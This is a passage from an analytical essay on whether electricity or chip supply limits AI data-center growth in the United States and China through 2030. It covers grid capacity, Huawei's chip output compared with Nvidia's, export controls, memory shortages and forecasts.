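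A cut of 0.25 percent over a year equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but most cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. Batteries or backup generators could cover many of them.

The estimate assumes that power can flow anywhere within a region, but a data center might still need a new local line or substation. It also assumes that the plants that met the past peak are available all year, although many shut down for maintenance in spring and autumn. Other new customers, such as factories, will also use some of the same spare capacity.

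Data center operators may not accept the cuts either. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple note that their contracts often limit downtime to less than an hour a year, and that air permits limit how long they can run diesel generators. One heat wave could force many sites to cut back at the same time. Google has agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, but CSIS's *Power Access for AI* says no framework rewards large customers for cutting demand when power is scarce.

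Regulators are still arguing over the rules for connecting large loads to the grid. PJM wanted the right to cut off large loads that had not brought matching new generation. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of that plan, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

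### What the United States can build by 2030

Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If about three-quarters of that was in the United States, the country would need nearly 80 GW more to reach 100 GW.

S&P Global expects the United States to add over 400 GW of generation and storage through 2030, including about 80 GW of gas. If gas counts at PJM's rate of 78 percent and everything else at the 13 percent rate for solar, the additions provide about 100 GW of firm capacity. Batteries should count for more than 13 percent, but retiring coal plants would offset some of the gain. S&P Global expects data centers to account for a little over half of the growth in demand through 2035. If they got half of the new firm capacity,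 they would be about 30 GW short. On-site plants and flexible data centers would have to cover that shortfall, which is about 40 percent of the Duke estimate.

That looks achievable nationally, but much harder in PJM's territory. Utilities there have promised 78 GW to large customers, but new plants in the pipeline would provide only 36 GW of firm capacity.

Very large training runs pose a separate problem because they need so much power in one place. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs could draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, while the largest US power plant can produce about 7 GW. Developers could split a run between several sites linked by fiber-optic cable.

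So far, the grid has not stopped US data centers from expanding. The power that utilities supply to them rose 25 percent in 2025, to about 64 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That figure must be closer to rated capacity than to average use, because US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of only 22 GW. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

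The United States is short of power it can deliver quickly, but the shortage mostly delays data centers and makes them more expensive. Epoch AI's estimate that the delay is "months, not years" is plausible for a rich company that already has turbines on order or can tolerate interruptions. A developer that insists on guaranteed grid power in Northern Virginia could be delayed by several years. The delays could also get worse towards 2030, once developers have used up the rental turbines and the sites with spare grid capacity.

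## Do chips or electricity limit AI in China, now and up to 2030?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Running them all would take roughly 3.5 GW, less than 4 percent of the extra load that China's grid could carry around the clock. Chips therefore limit AI in China today, and the third premise does not yet hold there. Electricity could become the limit by 2030, but only if Chinese chip factories expand much faster than most forecasters expect.

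### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

The production figure comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's plans. The study's forecast for Nvidia in the same year is 5.9 million chips, and Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. At the lowest precision that AI models commonly use, Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion calculations per second, about seven times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950.

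Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's to 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

This gap is between Nvidia and Huawei and doesn't measure the gap between the US and China, because Nvidia sells to much of the world and other Chinese firms make about a fifth of China's AI compute. The factor of seven also overstates Huawei's disadvantage for some work. When a chip is used to generate a model's answers, it spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the better version of the Ascend 950 is only a factor of two behind at that. On the other hand, Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.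 The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, couldn't finish the run, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### How the export controls cause the shortage

A chip's computing power depends heavily on how many transistors fit on it. Lithography machines print the transistors onto silicon, and export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China. SMIC, the company that manufactures Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

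Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, known as dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137 mm² phone chips work, but at the same defect rate only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would. The same formula gives about 18 percent for a 665 mm² die, roughly the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and about 35 percent for a 400 mm² die, roughly the size in the Ascend 950. Huawei therefore probably shrank its dies to get more working ones.

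Memory is an even tighter limit at the moment. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume. The estimate of 1.5 million chips breaks down as follows:

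| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of the amount smuggled is little more than a guess based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors.

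Huawei's earlier chips also depended on foreign silicon. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, equivalent in computing power to roughly a million H100s. That one breach of the export controls gave Huawei about as much computing power as all the chips it will produce in 2026.

### How much power the chips need

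Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, draws 559 kilowatts including its networking, as Shilov reports in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its directory of data centers, implies the same figure for the chips running at that site and about 1.8 kilowatts for the Ascend 950s due there in 2028. None of these figures includes cooling. If cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent, which is my assumption, an Ascend 950 needs about 2.3 kilowatts:

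1.5 million chips × 2.3 kilowatts = 3.5 GW

Adding the other Chinese chipmakers in proportion to their compute brings the total power demand to about 4.4 GW. China's spare firm capacity in mid-2026 could have supported about 93 GW of extra load. The estimate of power per chip would have to be too low by a factor of about 20 for electricity, rather than chips, to be the limit.

The chip shortage also casts doubt on the highest forecasts of electricity demand. If Chinese chip output stayed at its 2026 level, the chips made over the following four years would add about 18 GW of demand, or 154 TWh a year if they ran constantly. Data centers would then use about 325 TWh in 2030, which is close to the low forecasts and far below the 800 TWh that China's energy regulator expects. Imported chips and ordinary servers would add to this total, but the regulator seems to expect a much larger supply of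 chips.

### What satellite images of Horinger show

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images by counting and measuring the cooling units on each roof and calculating how much heat they could remove. Cooling capacity limits how much computing a building can hold, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat.

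Four buildings had enough cooling for AI and could together hold 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three were running by August 2026. The evidence included what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and colored smears in the images where fans were turning. The researchers expected the fourth to start by December.

They then used Huawei's past sales to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were inside. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This study uses a different basis for rating chips than the September study, so the 81,000 shouldn't be read as a share of Huawei's 880,000.

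Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Images can't show why Horinger isn't bigger, but sales figures suggest that the reason is a shortage of chips. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At the study's rating of 0.76 H100e each, all of them together would have about three-fifths of the compute of Colossus 2.

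Even the existing buildings may be partly empty. Epoch AI's directory lists the four buildings at 216 megawatts instead of 286 because only about 76 percent of the server racks in the Horinger area are occupied. The empty racks could be due to a lack of chips, weak demand or slow installation, but they don't seem to be due to a shortage of power.

### What extra power can buy

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best test of Jensen Huang's argument that abundant energy makes up for weaker chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Each of Huawei's Ascend chips delivers about a third of the compute of an Nvidia chip, but its system has more than five times as many, so it delivers about 1.7 times the compute in total. It uses about four times the power, or 2.3 to 2.5 times as much energy per calculation.

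China can easily afford the extra electricity. A CloudMatrix draws about 313 kilowatts more than Nvidia systems of equal computing power, which would draw about 246. At 5.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the price promised at the Zhongwei cloud park, the difference costs about $150,000 a year. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $57,000 per chip. At that rate a 384-chip system costs nearly $22 million, so the extra electricity each year costs less than 1 percent of the system's price. An analysis by Weijin Research, translated in Rui Ma's newsletter, compares only electricity bills and finds that Chinese operators pay about 40 percent more than American ones for the electricity behind each calculation, even though their power is cheaper.

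But the customer also needs about three Ascends to replace each Nvidia chip, and each Ascend uses scarce dies and memory. More electricity will not raise SMIC's yield or speed up CXMT's memory production. Patel and colleagues, who admired the system's engineering, also concluded that China as a whole is short of chips, not power.

The gap in power efficiency is also likely to grow. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the generation in this comparison. If so, the Ascend 910C would need about 12 times as much power as Rubin for the same work.

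### Could the real shortage be money?

American companies also invest four to five times as much in AI as their Chinese counterparts, according to a member of the team behind the forecast AI 2027 in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

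Money doesn't seem to be the main limit at present, though, because Huawei has no chips left over. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported the shortage in August, and in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The shortage must explain some of the spending gap, since companies can't spend money on chips that aren't available. Still, if the shortage ended, Chinese developers might run out of money well before they ran out of electricity.

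### Lawful imports from Nvidia

The Chinese government is causing part of the chip shortage itself. President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, in December 2025. In January 2026 the US government replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). By May, it had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip. But each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, which held back nearly all of them. In July a US official called the quantity that had arrived "very small" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

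Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies received about 10,000 chips each in August, out of allowances of up to 100,000 per firm. Beijing wanted most of the rest to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Electricity would be the limit there, but only because Beijing wants the chips kept in Hong Kong.

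An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, so ten firms buying 100,000 H200s each could have acquired the equivalent of around a million H100s, more than Huawei's output for the year. Beijing evidently cares enough about building up its own chip industry to forgo much of that compute.

By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, at least for now, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip sold for around $30,000, which is my guess, those sales come to about 80,000 chips. Huang's return as chief executive that month led lawmakers from both parties to demand tighter controls, BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) reports.

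### Smuggling and renting abroad

Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could help Huawei more than smuggled chips, because Huawei could use it to complete Chinese-made processors that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. That would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

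Guidance from the US export-control agency, BIS (2026), confirms that Chinese companies need a license to buy advanced US chips, even for their offices in other countries. Until recently, however, they could simply rent the same chips from a foreign data center. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the rules set no cap on how much one customer could rent and that nobody outside the cloud companies knew the total. Estimates of China's compute that count only chips inside the country are therefore too low.

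A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for data centers abroad that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major model releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to these data centers entirely, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI is already late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could delay it into 2027 or later. But the model's first delay came partly from American companies' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

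Moonshot seems to be limited more by chips than by electricity. It has access to China's electricity surplus at home, but it went abroad for computing and expects to slow down by half without that overseas computing.

### Forecasts to 2030

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will probably still be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, in both chip performance and the compute it produces. Somala and Bye expect that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei aims to make its chips seven times more powerful over two generations, mostly by using more silicon per chip and simpler arithmetic, and to link thousands of chips in each system. Nvidia is making many of the same improvements, on chips with better transistors.

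Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case, China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts do not take electricity into account.

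The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is just as pessimistic about China. It estimates that Huawei's computing power would be only 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, even under the very generous assumption that Huawei makes 4 million chips that year.

Official Chinese targets are less useful for judging what China wants by 2030. The national goal for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations per second, and China had reached 246 by June 2024, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. If the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, 300 exaflops is the computing power of only about 300,000 H100 chips. Huawei alone makes chips with nearly three times that computing power in 2026.

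According to Ma's newsletter, the bank Macquarie projected that through 2030 AI in China would need only 1 to 5 percent as much power as the country had added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States. China's low share is consistent with a continuing chip shortage there.

The more hopeful forecasts for China are for the years after 2030. The AI 2027 forecaster on LessWrong gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after that date, because it might master advanced lithography by then while American developers run into worse power shortages. Qingyuan Lin, the Bernstein analyst, also thinks a longer race helps China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) adds that the controls speed up China's chip industry more the longer they last, and Huang makes the same argument.

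Huawei's main hope for the 2030s is to stack layers of transistors, which would fit more of them on a chip without printing them smaller. China can still import many of the machines for this. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, raised density by 54 percent. But a phone chip is smaller and runs cooler than an Ascend AI chip, and the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser dies. China will probably narrow the gap over time, but it looks unlikely to catch up this decade.

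### When would power become the limit?

Suppose that Chinese chip output grows by the same factor, g, every year from 2027 to 2030, that power per chip stays the same and that every new chip keeps running. The new chips use up the 93 GW of spare supply when:

4.4 GW × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 93 GW

This gives a g of about 1.8, meaning chip output would have to grow by about 80 percent a year and reach about ten times its 2026 level in 2030. Counting half of China's batteries raises the spare supply to 160 GW, and chip output would then have to more than double every year, to about 20 times its 2026 level.

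Huawei's production did grow that fast in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. It can hardly keep up that pace, because about a third of this year's chips depend on foreign memory that is running out. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2028 output using only Chinese HBM is barely above 2026 output, so chips should remain the limit by a wide margin until then.

Huawei's chips for 2026 need about 4 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling. At that rate, one year's production in the optimistic case for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100e, would draw 48 to 72 GW. Better chips might halve the figure, but chips from 2028 and 2029 and those of other Chinese firms would also need power. A boom in Chinese memory could therefore make electricity a real constraint around 2030, first in places such as northern Hebei, where substations are already slow to arrive. Grid companies would have to start building substations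 before they knew whether the chips would come.
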